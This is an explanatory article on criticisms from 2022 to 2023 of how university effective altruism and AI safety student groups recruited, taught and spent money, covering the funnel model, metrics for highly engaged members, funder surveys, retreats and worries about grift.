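# Critiques of university effective altruism and AI safety student groups, 2022 to 2023

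## What the student groups did and who paid for them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It recruits heavily at universities through student groups that run courses, talks and retreats. During 2022 a growing number of groups began to do the same for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In 2022 and 2023 members and former organizers of both kinds of group criticized how they recruited, taught and spent money. Most of the debate took place on two public forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, and most of the evidence was personal testimony or small surveys.

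In early 2022, EA student groups were university clubs that tried to interest students in the movement's ideas, and then in careers working on the problems it ranks highest, such as global poverty, factory farming and threats to humanity's survival. The movement calls this community building. Some organizers received stipends. AI safety student groups taught students about the risks of advanced AI and the research meant to reduce them, without first asking them to care about altruism in general.

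There were few university EA or AI safety groups. The *EA Groups Survey 2020* covered 222 local groups, including city and national ones, or about 95% of those known. In 2022, one organizer counted more than 80 university EA groups, but only 16 university groups that ran significant AI safety activities. Most of those 16 were EA groups that also ran an AI reading course. The number of groups running significant AI safety activities had risen to about 30 by November 2022.

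### From the activities fair to a career

Some years earlier, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups with mentoring, materials and grants, had described the path it hoped a student would take. In CEA's *A Model of an EA Group*, a first-year student stops at the group's stall at the activities fair, leaves an email address and goes to an introductory talk, where she ticks a box on the feedback form to ask for a coffee meeting. An organizer then meets her one to one for 30 to 60 minutes, finds out what interests her, and gives her some links and a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to EA. CEA also recommended sending Facebook messages to people met at events, describing this as "direct and hard to avoid".

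By 2022 the usual next step was the intro fellowship, a free reading course of about six to ten weeks (Columbia's group called its version Arete). Each week, a few students did perhaps two hours of reading and then met with a facilitator for an hour or so of discussion. The AI equivalent was AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It required two and a half hours of preparation and 90 minutes of discussion a week. At Georgia Tech, 33 students took it in spring 2022, about 30 of whom had had no earlier contact with the EA group.

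Socials and retreats came next. In CEA's experience, free pizza was "an incredible predictor of event attendance" at socials. Retreats lasted several days, usually with all expenses paid, and let students meet each other and professionals. Students who were still keen might go to EA Global, the movement's main conference, and have another one-to-one meeting, this time about their career plans. Those who completed this path either took a job on a problem the movement considers pressing or ran a group themselves and held coffee meetings with the next year's students.

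Real paths were less orderly, though some came close. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* collects the stories of people whose work she thought valuable. One of them, Gabriel Wu, received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, as a new student at Harvard. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss these threats, attended a long workshop in California and then a technical bootcamp, became director of Harvard's AI safety group, and ended up in alignment research at OpenAI. Bergal says she picked her cases, so they show that the path existed but can't be used to estimate how many students left it.

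### The funnel as organizers described it

CEA called the whole sequence the funnel, a model of recruitment in which many people hear of the ideas and fewer reach each later stage of commitment. CEA took the image from sales, where many people show interest in a product, some buy it, and some of those come back. CEA's *The Funnel Model* lists the stages as audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership. CEA's *The Concentric Circles model* defines a follower as someone who has generally spent a couple of hours on EA, and a participant as someone who has spent a couple of days. CEA added that it was not selling products, and that members of a community, unlike customers, affect how engaged the others become. A garbled understanding at any stage would therefore spread.

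Cullen O'Keefe's *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19* is the clearest statement of how a group planned around this. O'Keefe, who was then president of the student group for all of Harvard's schools except the undergraduate college, proposed a single test for each activity: "How will this activity move people further down the funnel?"

He argued first that EA organizations had money but lacked people. In a survey he cited, they rated their funding constraint at 1.3 out of 4 and said they would need $250,000 to part with their most recent junior hire for three years. He also thought that some people could do many times more good than others, and that Harvard offered access to young, well-connected students with flexible careers. He therefore expected most of the group's value to come from a few "Core EAs", people who give EA considerations at least 80% of the weight when they choose a career.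 He thought bringing a few students all the way through mattered more than moving everybody one stage along.

O'Keefe distrusted broad "introduction to EA" events because he thought a subtle set of ideas comes across badly in one sitting, though he still found talks and fairs worth running. He favoured early one-to-ones, to begin screening for reliability and to start friendships. He gave structured socials priority over campaigns for donation pledges, since getting newcomers to "feel at home in and strongly identify with EA" seemed one of the best ways to keep them. Holly Elmore, who read his draft, felt uneasy that the plan seemed to make EA "into a secret society", and O'Keefe printed her comment in a footnote.

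By 2022 the usual term for the most committed members was "highly engaged EA" (HEA), meaning someone who gives most of their working energy to EA causes. CEA measured a group's success by its number of HEAs, but its working definition was looser. It counted people who had a good understanding of EA principles and high-quality reasoning, and who were taking significant actions based on these, "like career plans". Students could therefore qualify before starting a career. The count could also be made by the organizer whose work it was used to judge. In its 2020 annual review, CEA reported that Brown's group had gone from no HEAs to 37 within a year, and the group's organizer had identified them.

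### The case for the groups

CEA's most ambitious pitch was its advertisement for Campus Specialists, full-time organizers it would employ at a short list of top universities. CEA argued that such universities had hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people, at the last age when most people seriously consider so many possible careers. It hoped each campus would send at least eight people a year into work on the most important problems, and thought the best specialists could help about ten do so.

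CEA then valued them at $80 million. If each of ten alumni creates $2 million of extra value a year over a 40-year career, and future value is discounted at 20% a year, one career is worth nearly $10 million today. Ten such careers, starting after a delay of about a year, are worth roughly CEA's figure. CEA conceded that the true figure was several times lower, because some of these people would have found the movement anyway, but even the reduced figure is far more than any organizer's salary. The estimate depends heavily on the $2 million, which is poorly supported. CEA's only support for it was a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization in the same movement, that a person in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year.

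Better evidence came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that became the main funder of student organizers in 2022. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people whom it and its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Most worked on or were interested in projects inspired by longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Respondents rated 34 influences on them, including organizations, books and local groups. Open Philanthropy gave ten points for "helped me a lot", three for "helped" and one for "slightly helped", with matching negative scores for hindrances. It used each influence's share of all the points as one measure of its share of the credit.

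In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel, who announced Open Philanthropy's new fellowships for student organizers, reported the result they thought mattered most. On the measure Zabel considered best suited to the question, EA groups received 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and EA-adjacent sources. Student groups received between two thirds and three quarters of that, or roughly 4–5% of the total. This is a relatively large share, since an even split among 34 influences would give each just under 3%, and no influence in the 2020 survey took more than 10% of the points.

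The credit was also very concentrated. Open Philanthropy calculated that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points that went to groups of any kind, or 53% after it weighted respondents by the value it expected from their careers. The comparison is a little unfair to the other groups because these were older than most, but the survey is much better evidence for having a few strong groups than for having one on every campus.

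This measure shows that people whose work the funder valued remember a student group as part of how they got there. It provides very little information about students whom a group put off, or who started down the path and left it, because Open Philanthropy did not survey them. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, described the results as mainly data about success stories. The survey also did not compare respondents with similar students who had no group to join. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their lives. In a sample of 50 respondents, Open Philanthropy found that about 20% contradicted themselves between different parts of the form about which influences had helped most. A fair number had founded or run the group they credited, so some of the credit belongs to the experience of organizing rather than to anything the group did for ordinary members. Rose estimated that most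 of the influence dated from 2015 to 2018, before the period the critics wrote about.

A second survey, in 2023, covered later years, mainly 2020 to 2022. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, unprompted, among the four most important influences on their careers, making it the most common answer. Bergal warned that some respondents came through organizations that do this kind of recruiting themselves, and that people may be more likely to think of a funder's projects when the funder sends the questionnaire. The two surveys make it hard to believe that the groups had no effect on careers, but they do not show whether the effect was worth the cost or how many people the same methods drove away.

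### Who paid

CEA covered group expenses through its Group Support Funding and offered new groups money and guidance through an accelerator programme. It had also paid some organizers for their time, first with one-year grants and then through Campus Specialist jobs. It said Campus Specialists could be managing "a multi-million dollar budget within three years". CEA later discontinued those jobs and referred applicants to Open Philanthropy.

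The EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grant-maker for projects that support the movement, had also funded student groups, accepting just under 85% of their applications. In August 2022 it stopped funding university groups and referred them to Open Philanthropy and CEA. Its managers were short of time, and they thought student organizers influenced the movement's culture enough to deserve a funder who could study this area properly. They saw a drawback in centralizing more of the decisions, since one funder's mistake would then affect groups everywhere.

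That funder was now Open Philanthropy, whose University Group Organizer Fellowship paid for organizers' time and group expenses at any university in almost any country. The fellowship also covered groups on AI safety, forecasting or rationality that had no EA label. It did not provide mentoring itself. By August, Bergal and Zabel had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. A second programme, the Century Fellowship, supported a few people early in their careers for two years, including full-time organizers. Zabel wanted community building to be "a highly compelling career path", but acknowledged that better pay could attract people who did not share the funder's goals.

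Many people also expected much more money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Estimates earlier in 2022 had put his fortune at $24 billion, Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022), and it made substantial donations to groups that promote EA. In August Zabel was still writing of "the abundance of funding in the space right now".

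FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. The fund stopped making grants and left some it had promised unpaid. Some university researchers never received their money, while others tried to return theirs before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters story summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, kept paying student organizers.

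Three of the four main critical posts appeared before the collapse, while money was still plentiful:

- April 2022: *The Vultures Are Circling*, anonymous
- April 2022: *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, by George Rosenfeld
- May 2022: *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, by Theo Hawking
- August 2023: *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by Dave Banerjee

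## How recruiting and teaching shaped who joined and what they believed

Critics complained that student groups attracted the wrong people and led students to adopt beliefs for bad reasons. People in the debate often conflated these complaints, but either could be true without the other. A group might drive away sceptics and still reason carefully with those who stayed, or it might recruit a wide range of students and then pressure them to agree.

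### The argument that groups selected the wrong people

The fullest account of the recruitment problem is Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). Hawking had known about EA for years when he arrived at university, but his local group put him off at once. It advertised walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which reminded him of student religious groups. Other students told him that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future income. He warmed to EA slowly, through older members who never tried to convert him.

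Hawking argued that organizers can tell fairly easily whether a student has become a highly engaged EA (HEA), but that a group's influence on everyone else is much harder to measure. He didn't know whether one EA in government policy was worth more than a hundred civil servants who had thought seriously about EA ideas and knew someone in the movement to call. The one EA, though, would be much easier to point to as a success. In AI safety, however, he thought one person doing the work was worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely approved of it.

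He then applied Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The people who set the movement's strategy wanted more HEAs, but they also wanted good coordination and good epistemics, meaning good habits for forming, testing and revising beliefs. Students who had finished about a year of university heard a simpler instruction to make other people enthusiastic and have more HEAs by the end of the year. The quickest way to do that is to spend time on the people who agree soonest.

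Hawking imagined two students at the first session of an intro fellowship. Alice has talked to communists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, so she is used to hearing arguments she can't immediately answer. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, don't really reply, and keep building on them. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. He finds the arguments persuasive, partly wants them to be true, and wouldn't know how to find out if they were false. An organizer who needs highly engaged effective altruists would rather talk to Bob about running a group than to Alice about moral philosophy. Hawking called this model speculative, though a friend of his had an experience much like Alice's in a real fellowship.

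Organizers rarely notice the loss. Alice goes home, and if anyone asks why, she gives whatever answer ends the conversation. Students whose friends have warned them off never turn up. Meanwhile, Bob becomes an organizer and uses the methods that worked on him. Rapid growth makes this worse because a smaller share of members have the experience to correct him. If membership doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year, at least half the members have under a year's experience, and more than half if anyone has left. The doubling is Hawking's assumption, but the number of university groups with significant AI safety activities did nearly double during 2022.

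He thought the movement was losing people it particularly needed. Its leaders had ranked policy expertise, management and judgement about priorities above technical AI skill in a list of the skills it lacked. He argued that people with good judgement about priorities are the ones who find flaws in an argument when they first hear it. One commenter noted that the list was nearly three years old.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal had already objected to the funnel on related grounds, arguing that it represents people as moving in one direction through fixed stages and measures what they contribute to the movement rather than to the world. They drew on about 22 long interviews, most of them from 2019, with EAs who were considering or making a career change. One interviewee, whom they call Daniel, read 80,000 Hours early on, did his own research, and trained as a nurse practitioner so that he could give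 away half his income. He had hardly any contact with his local EA community, so an organizer who counted only regular attendees would have missed him.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal also criticized the funnel for ignoring people who leave EA, but their own interviews left out these people too, because they had chosen interviewees who were still EAs. They proposed tracking each person's relationship with EA over time, though they conceded that this would give organizers less guidance on whom to help first.

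### How other organizers replied

Hawking's concrete examples were organizers who read introductory talks from prepared scripts and organizers who recorded students' conversations in a contact database without asking. Several commenters found this normal. One had run recruitment for a sorority, which kept similar records and called them a "Potential New Member Sheet". Another had imagined a sales script for one-to-one meetings, but saw nothing wrong with a standard talk after someone linked to the published ones. More commenters defended the record-keeping than the secrecy. The former sorority recruiter now worked with a group that asked permission before taking notes, and another commenter who liked the databases wanted organizers to tell students about them.

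James Aung worked for the Global Challenges Project, which published one of those ready-made talks. In his reply to Hawking, he accepted the advice but doubted the explanation. He wrote that most groups were small and somewhat chaotic, and that their organizers had only a few hours a week. In his view, they talked to students who already agreed because that was easier, not because they were maximizing a number. He thought pressure from funders to produce HEAs would be very bad, but he had seen little sign of it and asked for counterexamples.

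Alice would still leave if Aung is right, but the remedy would be different. Hawking wanted organizers to stop thinking in terms of producing highly engaged effective altruists (HEAs), whereas Aung wanted to give groups more resources so that they would have time for people like Alice.

Four years later, Harri Besceli's *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) gave an example of the pressure Aung asked about. Besceli managed CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, when CEA judged the grants mainly by whether group members had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. He now thinks this was a mistake, because organizers were giving career advice while their own funding depended on what the student chose. He could not say how much this had changed their behaviour. CEA was looking at jobs rather than HEAs, but his account shows that a funder did reward organizers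 for results of this kind.

Another commenter on Hawking's post had recently talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania. These organizers tended to aim for members who did good research, found good jobs or started projects, and cared less about how strongly members identified with EA. The commenter admitted that the organizers might have been describing their aims differently to different people. The account is still relevant because the Stanford and Harvard groups were among the few that stood out in Open Philanthropy's survey. It suggests that organizers at some of the most influential groups knew the difference between commitment and ability. Aiming for ability is better, but it would not by itself stop sceptics from leaving after the first session.

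Commenters also disagreed somewhat about how organizers were chosen. One, who had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for EA jobs and grants, said that how a person thinks usually mattered much more than commitment. Another, who knew of about five cases, replied that leaders seemed less strict when choosing community builders and cared more about friendliness and productivity. The first commenter partly agreed. CEA's accelerator for new groups asked for at least one organizer who had spent 25 hours on EA ideas, which could include an intro fellowship. A staff member said this was a minimum and that CEA screened applicants further.

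Only one organizer in the thread, at Cambridge in England, tried to count the people who had walked away. At a fair for new students, the organizer's colleagues happened to be running a separate table just beyond the EA one, and they overheard about ten groups of three saying they thought EA was a cult. Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, so the organizer estimated that 1% to 2% had reacted this way.

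A critic replied that the movement should not change useful methods because of a few sarcastic 18-year-olds, and should instead listen to capable people who had considered EA and rejected it. The organizer answered that these were students at a top university, that others would hear them, and that many had probably encountered EA before that day, though it was too late to check. The percentage is of little use to either side because it divides the number of people overheard by everyone at the fair, rather than by those who had stopped at the EA table or already knew about the group.

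Another commenter thought some of this suspicion was reasonable and would never go away. EA hopes for a great deal from its most committed members, and people who notice this may sensibly keep their distance. On this view, a group that hid its ambitions would put off fewer students but be less honest. This is a good reply to the complaint that EA seems demanding, but it doesn't excuse facilitators who have no answer to Alice.

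Introductory talks can influence people who decline to join. Hawking described a friend who went to one, felt that she couldn't "half-join", and stayed out. When she faced big ethical questions, she still asked herself what an EA would do, and she took up a career that 80,000 Hours recommended. Two commenters counted her as a success. If they are right, the count of highly engaged EAs (HEAs) understated what that talk achieved. That would support Hawking's doubts about the measure but weaken his claim that the methods failed.

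Hawking suggested offering pizza to students who had dropped out of a fellowship if they would explain why. That would have produced better evidence than anything in the thread, where most people on both sides relied on what they had heard from friends.

### How students came to prioritize AI safety

Dave Banerjee's complaint in 2023 was mainly about how the people around him shaped his beliefs. As a first-year student at Columbia he took the Arete fellowship, and within three months he was in San Francisco for an EA Global conference and a retreat for longtermist organizers. He knew that he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone he met said AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it too. After a year as president of Columbia's group, he concluded that he had been fooled, and he left.

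Banerjee described the fellowship as a series of weekly revelations. Students learn that they can do an immense amount of good, then that some charities are far better than others, then that animals matter. In the fourth week they hear that the world might end, in the fifth that they should care about future people, and in the sixth that AI may kill everyone. The seventh week is set aside for students to form their own views, but the facilitator lectures anyone who disagrees. In the eighth they learn which conferences and retreats to apply for. Banerjee said he was exaggerating, but he thought this account was close to the truth when an excited new organizer ran the course.

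The argument is partly about selection. Students who liked the weeks on poverty and animals but rejected the later ones might conclude that EA had no place for them, so the group would gradually fill with people who worried about AI. His own experience at the retreat was different because he changed his mind there, without being able to check what he was told.

Banerjee's most concrete evidence was his own conduct as a facilitator. In the last week of one fellowship, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two named global health, one named climate change, and two named AI safety, although those two had never studied or worked on AI. Banerjee thought this should have worried him, but he encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

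Five students are too few to show what fellowships generally do, and three of them finished the course without adopting the view it supposedly instilled. Banerjee also applied the test of expertise unevenly, because he did not ask whether the students who chose global health knew any epidemiology. His reason was that a student needs more evidence to adopt an unusual priority than a familiar one. The story does show how an organizer can reward a conclusion without arguing for it, by giving opportunities to the students who reach it.

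Banerjee also thought members were deferring to others without admitting it. EA asks people to do cause prioritization, which means deciding which problems most deserve time and money. Yet nearly every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He accepted that everyone has to rely on other people's judgement for much of this, but members were reluctant to say so because working out one's priorities was supposed to be central to EA. Only members who doubted AI safety had to explain themselves. He proposed fellowships in which students would write out their own reasoning.

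The unequal burden of explanation is stronger evidence of bad reasoning than agreement is, because it would push students towards AI safety whether or not the arguments were good. Agreement alone doesn't show that the reasoning was bad, since people also converge on good arguments. William MacAskill, replying to Banerjee, said he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, and worried that his views would be very different if he had been in other social circles. He thought leading researchers were often less certain than the atmosphere around them suggested, and proposed that AI safety have its own movement.

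Banerjee suspected, however, that he was overestimating facilitators, and that most people who became highly engaged had already held views close to EA's when they arrived. If so, the fellowship sorted students more than it persuaded them. One organizer roughly estimated that only 2–10% of students who started an intro fellowship stayed engaged with EA afterwards, which fits this explanation better than Banerjee's description of the groups as factories.

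### The case for faster teaching and for retreats

Banerjee thought students were changing their minds too quickly, but other organizers thought the fellowships were too slow. Ashley Lin, who helped run the group at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that an hour's discussion a week bored the most eager students. She had stayed up all night reading when she first found 80,000 Hours. She thought other work made students in a weekly course forget one meeting before the next, and that seminars didn't allow for life-changing late-night conversations.

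Lin suggested several replacements:

- a three-day retreat that covered the whole syllabus
- a course that students took at their own pace
- a course built around small projects instead of readings
- a three-week sprint to find the most promising students, whom organizers would then pursue "aggressively"

The three-week sprint comes close to what Hawking feared, because it favours students who agree quickly. Eight weeks gave students time to think and to discuss the arguments with other people. Lin saw some of the danger herself, writing that if she changed her career after a three-day retreat, her parents would be upset and she would be a little suspicious too.

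In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (2022), the forum user tlevin argued that retreats should be a top priority for university groups, perhaps the top one. He based this on a story he kept hearing in one-to-one conversations, many of them at EA conferences. People had already thought EA's priorities were basically right but had carried on with other work until a retreat made them feel they should change their lives. Retreats had helped keep these people in the movement, so he was unlikely to hear from anyone who had gone home alienated. One commenter had made many useful connections at retreats without becoming much more motivated.

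Banerjee accepted that retreats were powerful, but he thought they worked by weakening people's defences. Students are in an unfamiliar place, where disagreeing with an organizer makes them stand out. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, and because the purpose is to meet people, they have no time to read the counterarguments. If they check the claims afterwards, they already believe them too strongly.

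These accounts mostly describe people at different stages. The people in tlevin's story had already accepted the arguments and needed a push to act on them, while Banerjee was hearing many of the arguments for the first time. A retreat might therefore help students who have already spent months on the ideas but harm those new to them. That possibility counts against Lin's plan to cover the whole syllabus in three days.

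The content could matter as much as the timing. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, said the center had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this was risky, but was impressed that the workshops used it only to teach methods of thinking. Many staff were extremely worried about human extinction, yet the commenter never heard them discuss applying the methods to AI safety.

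Retreats did not always convert people. Banerjee organized one for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Pennsylvania. He thought it went well socially, but none of the participants came away taking EA seriously, and he felt he had failed. He knew converting people was not supposed to be the goal, but he had been judging himself by it anyway.

In August 2023, tlevin said he no longer endorsed his own post. He now thought groups should mainly help students learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs, usually through co-working and discussion on campus. He cited the success of Harvard's AI safety group and Banerjee's criticism of retreats, and said retreats cost more than he had realized.

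### The dispute over growth in 2026

CEA still counts HEAs. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that between 2024 and 2025 the number rose from 36 to 84 at the universities in CEA's pilot programme, and from about 200 to about 275 at the groups in its larger support programme. At least 48 of the 84 had therefore not been counted the year before. Hawking worried about this sort of growth, although some of the 48 may be experienced members of groups that CEA had only recently started to help.

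The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now openly discusses the risks of growth, among which Li and colleagues listed damage to culture and epistemics. They wrote that CEA does not lower important standards to meet its targets and that it uses the figures alongside its own judgement. They acknowledged that the figures do not show how many people would have done the same things without CEA.

Complaints about how the groups shaped belief have also persisted. After a weekend gathering of British organizers, one of them wrote that they knew many people who felt obliged to work on AI safety but were not convinced by the case for it. Besceli argued more broadly that a movement cannot treat "How can I do the most good?" as an open question while steering people towards answers its organizers have already chosen. Apart from his experience with grants, his evidence was mostly his own impressions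 and a 2022 Twitter poll.

Tristan Katz, who is involved in EA in Switzerland, thought this was very little evidence. He compared community builders to science teachers, who explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and still encourage students to ask questions. Another commenter asked whether EA's conclusions deserved that much confidence, and Katz replied that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. That weakens the analogy, since a teacher of a disputed subject has more reason to present the other side.

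Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work on growth, replied to Besceli that raising a question helps no one unless someone acts on it. She agreed that every metric risks Goodharting, and asked for any evidence that CEA's methods were harming the community. The best data anyone offered came from the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction had stayed stable, though people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. CEA adopted its growth strategy too late for that survey to capture much of the strategy's effect, and a survey of members is unlikely to reach students who left after one meeting.

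## Spending on students: appearances, incentives and organizers' pay

Some students distrusted the groups simply because they seemed to have too much money. In April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, George Rosenfeld raised two worries about the spending. The first was optics, or how it looked to outsiders, whether or not it was justified. The second was epistemics, because a student who gains from holding a belief is a poor judge of it. Other writers added a worry about grift, that generous funding attracts people who only pretend to hold the beliefs.

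These problems need different remedies. A group can improve how its spending looks by explaining it or making it less visible, but that does little to change students' private incentives. Stricter vetting might catch applicants who only pretend to agree, but not those who have persuaded themselves that they do.

### Rosenfeld's two worries

Rosenfeld thought the extra engagement probably justified most of the spending, and he wasn't confident that his concerns called for much change. But the culture had shifted. A few years earlier, people at EA meet-ups had felt uneasy about expensive restaurants because the money could have gone to effective charities. By 2022, groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to get students talking.

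He now answered more objections to EA's spending than to its ideas. People asked whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of the movement's money. Others asked whether anyone seriously believed that sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective thing to do. Some of these critics were committed members. He worried most about people who come to EA through global health and hear that the movement has more money than it can spend well, when they know that malaria still exists.

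Rosenfeld explained the epistemic worry by describing a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, looks for ways to get involved, and learns that EA organizations will pay her for her time and fly her to conferences around the world if she starts a longtermist group. No other student society offers her anything as good. Rosenfeld asked how much time she would spend criticizing longtermism, and how likely she would be to walk away if she was unsure about it. He had met several organizers who were not convinced of longtermism but pursued it anyway for the money. He had also heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, pretending to be EAs to get a free trip.

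The student in Rosenfeld's example doesn't have to deceive anyone, which makes the problem hard to detect. Longtermism was the best-funded part of EA, and Rosenfeld thought it was also where people got the least feedback on whether their work was succeeding, so a mistake could last a long time. Arjun, an organizer who had just started a group at the University of Illinois, described the same pressure in *Big EA and its infinite money printer* (2022). He had no strong view on longtermism yet, but had a very strong impression that supporting it would serve his material and social interests.

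Rosenfeld proposed modest changes. Groups could publish rough cost-benefit estimates for retreats and socials, book cheaper hotels, and stop advertising that people with money wanted to pay students to do things. Funders could say clearly that grants did not depend on agreement. Only the last proposal does much about the first-year student's incentive, and she might not believe the funders' assurance.

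### The argument about grift

Earlier the same month, a forum user called CitizenTen had warned in *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022) that people were pretending to care about EA causes to get grants. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of chat servers where people worked out how to game the applications. CitizenTen still did not want funders to take fewer risks, test applicants' loyalty to EA views or give less to the young. The post said the problem had "yet to become an actual problem". When a commenter asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote.

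Ben Kuhn argued in more detail in May that, without countermeasures, grifters would end up taking closer to 100% of EA funding than half. Losing half would only halve the movement's effectiveness, he reasoned, which is not much when some projects do many times more good than others. But he thought the share would grow because grifters aim only at money and power, so they tend to get more of both than people who are trying to improve the world. They also prefer to work with each other, and they have reason to keep accurate information from anyone who might expose them. Honest people find all this unpleasant and leave.

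Kuhn took this model from large companies. A friend had told him about a manager whose group was so badly run that senior people elsewhere in the company signed a memo opposing his promotion. The manager was passed over that time but promoted in the next round. Kuhn's evidence from EA was much thinner. He had heard second-hand remarks about easy money, and had met one grant recipient who admitted that the case for their project was weak by the donor's stated values.

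One commenter doubted that grifters could rise in this way, arguing that they might win a first grant but would need results to win more, and that someone who kept producing results might no longer be a grifter. Another thought that grifting was a matter of degree, and worried that out of ten sincere people, the one most prone to it would gain the most influence. The argument that grifters would need results is weak for student groups in particular. In Open Philanthropy's announcement that August, Zabel acknowledged that an organizer's output is relatively hard to measure and that the foundation had limited capacity to check it.

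Arjun thought the worries about grift were overrated, although his own members found the spending strange. They considered EA retreats decadent, and he doubted they would come to meetings without free food. He divided people who take EA money into true believers, "coincidental allies" who would be doing the same work anyway, sympathizers who would do it only for pay, and literal grifters, who lie. If a funder pays students $100 an hour for a project that the funder thinks is worth $200 and the students think is worth less than $50, the students may feel like grifters, but they have deceived nobody. Arjun admitted that this looks bad to newcomers and that a real grifter could pass as a sympathizer.

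The collapse of FTX cut this debate short, but new money has revived it. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) warned that donations from people in the AI industry could make the old problems worse. In May 2026 another forum post, *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026), asked whether it was wise to publicize forecasts of $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropy. A community builder who replied was also alarmed about the effect on EA's culture, but wanted funders to invest in careful grant-making and stop calling people vultures for seeking funding.

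### The case against frugality

Rosenfeld's post drew 187 comments, many of which defended the spending. One commenter said EA's earlier reluctance to pay for retreats and student groups had put them off slightly, because the benefits seemed to exceed the costs so clearly that holding back suggested people didn't take their ideals seriously. Another, who hired staff, said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above market rates more often than they asked why it paid so much.

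Groups can also be frugal without thinking. A group that won't pay for a bigger table at a student fair saves a little money but may lose sign-ups. A commenter had also seen organizers make the opposite mistake. They correctly decided that they shouldn't spend half an hour of a meeting saving $10 on food, but then concluded that saving thousands wasn't worth a few hours of one person's time.

Pay also affects who can organize. Rosenfeld himself thought it could open community building to people from different socioeconomic backgrounds, since a student who needs a job during term can't easily run a club unpaid. This is a good argument for wages, but not for lavish events. One commenter described an EA party that wasted hundreds of pounds on food. Another commenter had been to a similar party, where a guest said such habits alienated young EAs from less privileged backgrounds.

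One commenter objected that the whole discussion of optics rested on anecdote, since Rosenfeld's support for his claim that "many" EAs were uncomfortable was two blog posts and the comments on them. The commenter thought that repeating a few casual remarks could create the bad image people feared, and asked for a proper survey.

In the same thread, tlevin shared results from an anonymous feedback form for Harvard EA's spring retreat, which asked how uncomfortable the spending made people on a scale of 1 to 10. The 18 answers had a mean of 3.1 and a median of 3, and the most common answer was 1. One person answered 9 but also praised the arrangements, wanted to be more involved in EA afterwards, and suggested adding daily Covid tests, which would have cost more. Another commenter wondered whether this person had read the scale backwards, and tlevin thought this was possible. If the person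 meant 2, the mean falls to about 2.7.

These answers suggest that the spending did not upset most people at the retreat. They can't show whether it put off other students, because anyone who strongly disliked free retreats would probably not have gone. tlevin acknowledged this limit.

### Whether higher pay was worth it

Open Philanthropy decided in August 2022 to pay organizers somewhat more than before. In her part of Bergal and Zabel's announcement, Zabel argued that the work was demanding because organizers had to master hard subjects while still very young, mentor their peers and run large events, often without a full-time manager. She also thought that moderate differences between organizers could greatly affect how many people a group helped.

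Setting aside other risks, she was "pretty confident" that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it made a university 5 percentage points more likely to have a very strong group instead of a median one. She thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members.

If each university has one paid organizer who works 300 hours a year (ten hours a week for 30 weeks), the raise costs $4,500 per university. Paying it at 20 universities costs $90,000. If it raises each university's chance of having a very strong group by Zabel's 5 percentage points, the funder can expect one extra very strong group that year. With three organizers per university, that extra group costs $270,000. With one organizer per university but a gain of only 1 point, it costs $450,000.

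Whether $90,000 is a good price depends on what the extra group achieves. On CEA's doubtful figure of nearly $10 million per high-impact career, the group would be worth the money if it produced about a hundredth of one such career. At values that high, almost any raise that does some good looks worthwhile, so the argument depends mostly on whether higher pay improves groups at all. Zabel wasn't sure that higher pay would bring the 5 points, and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

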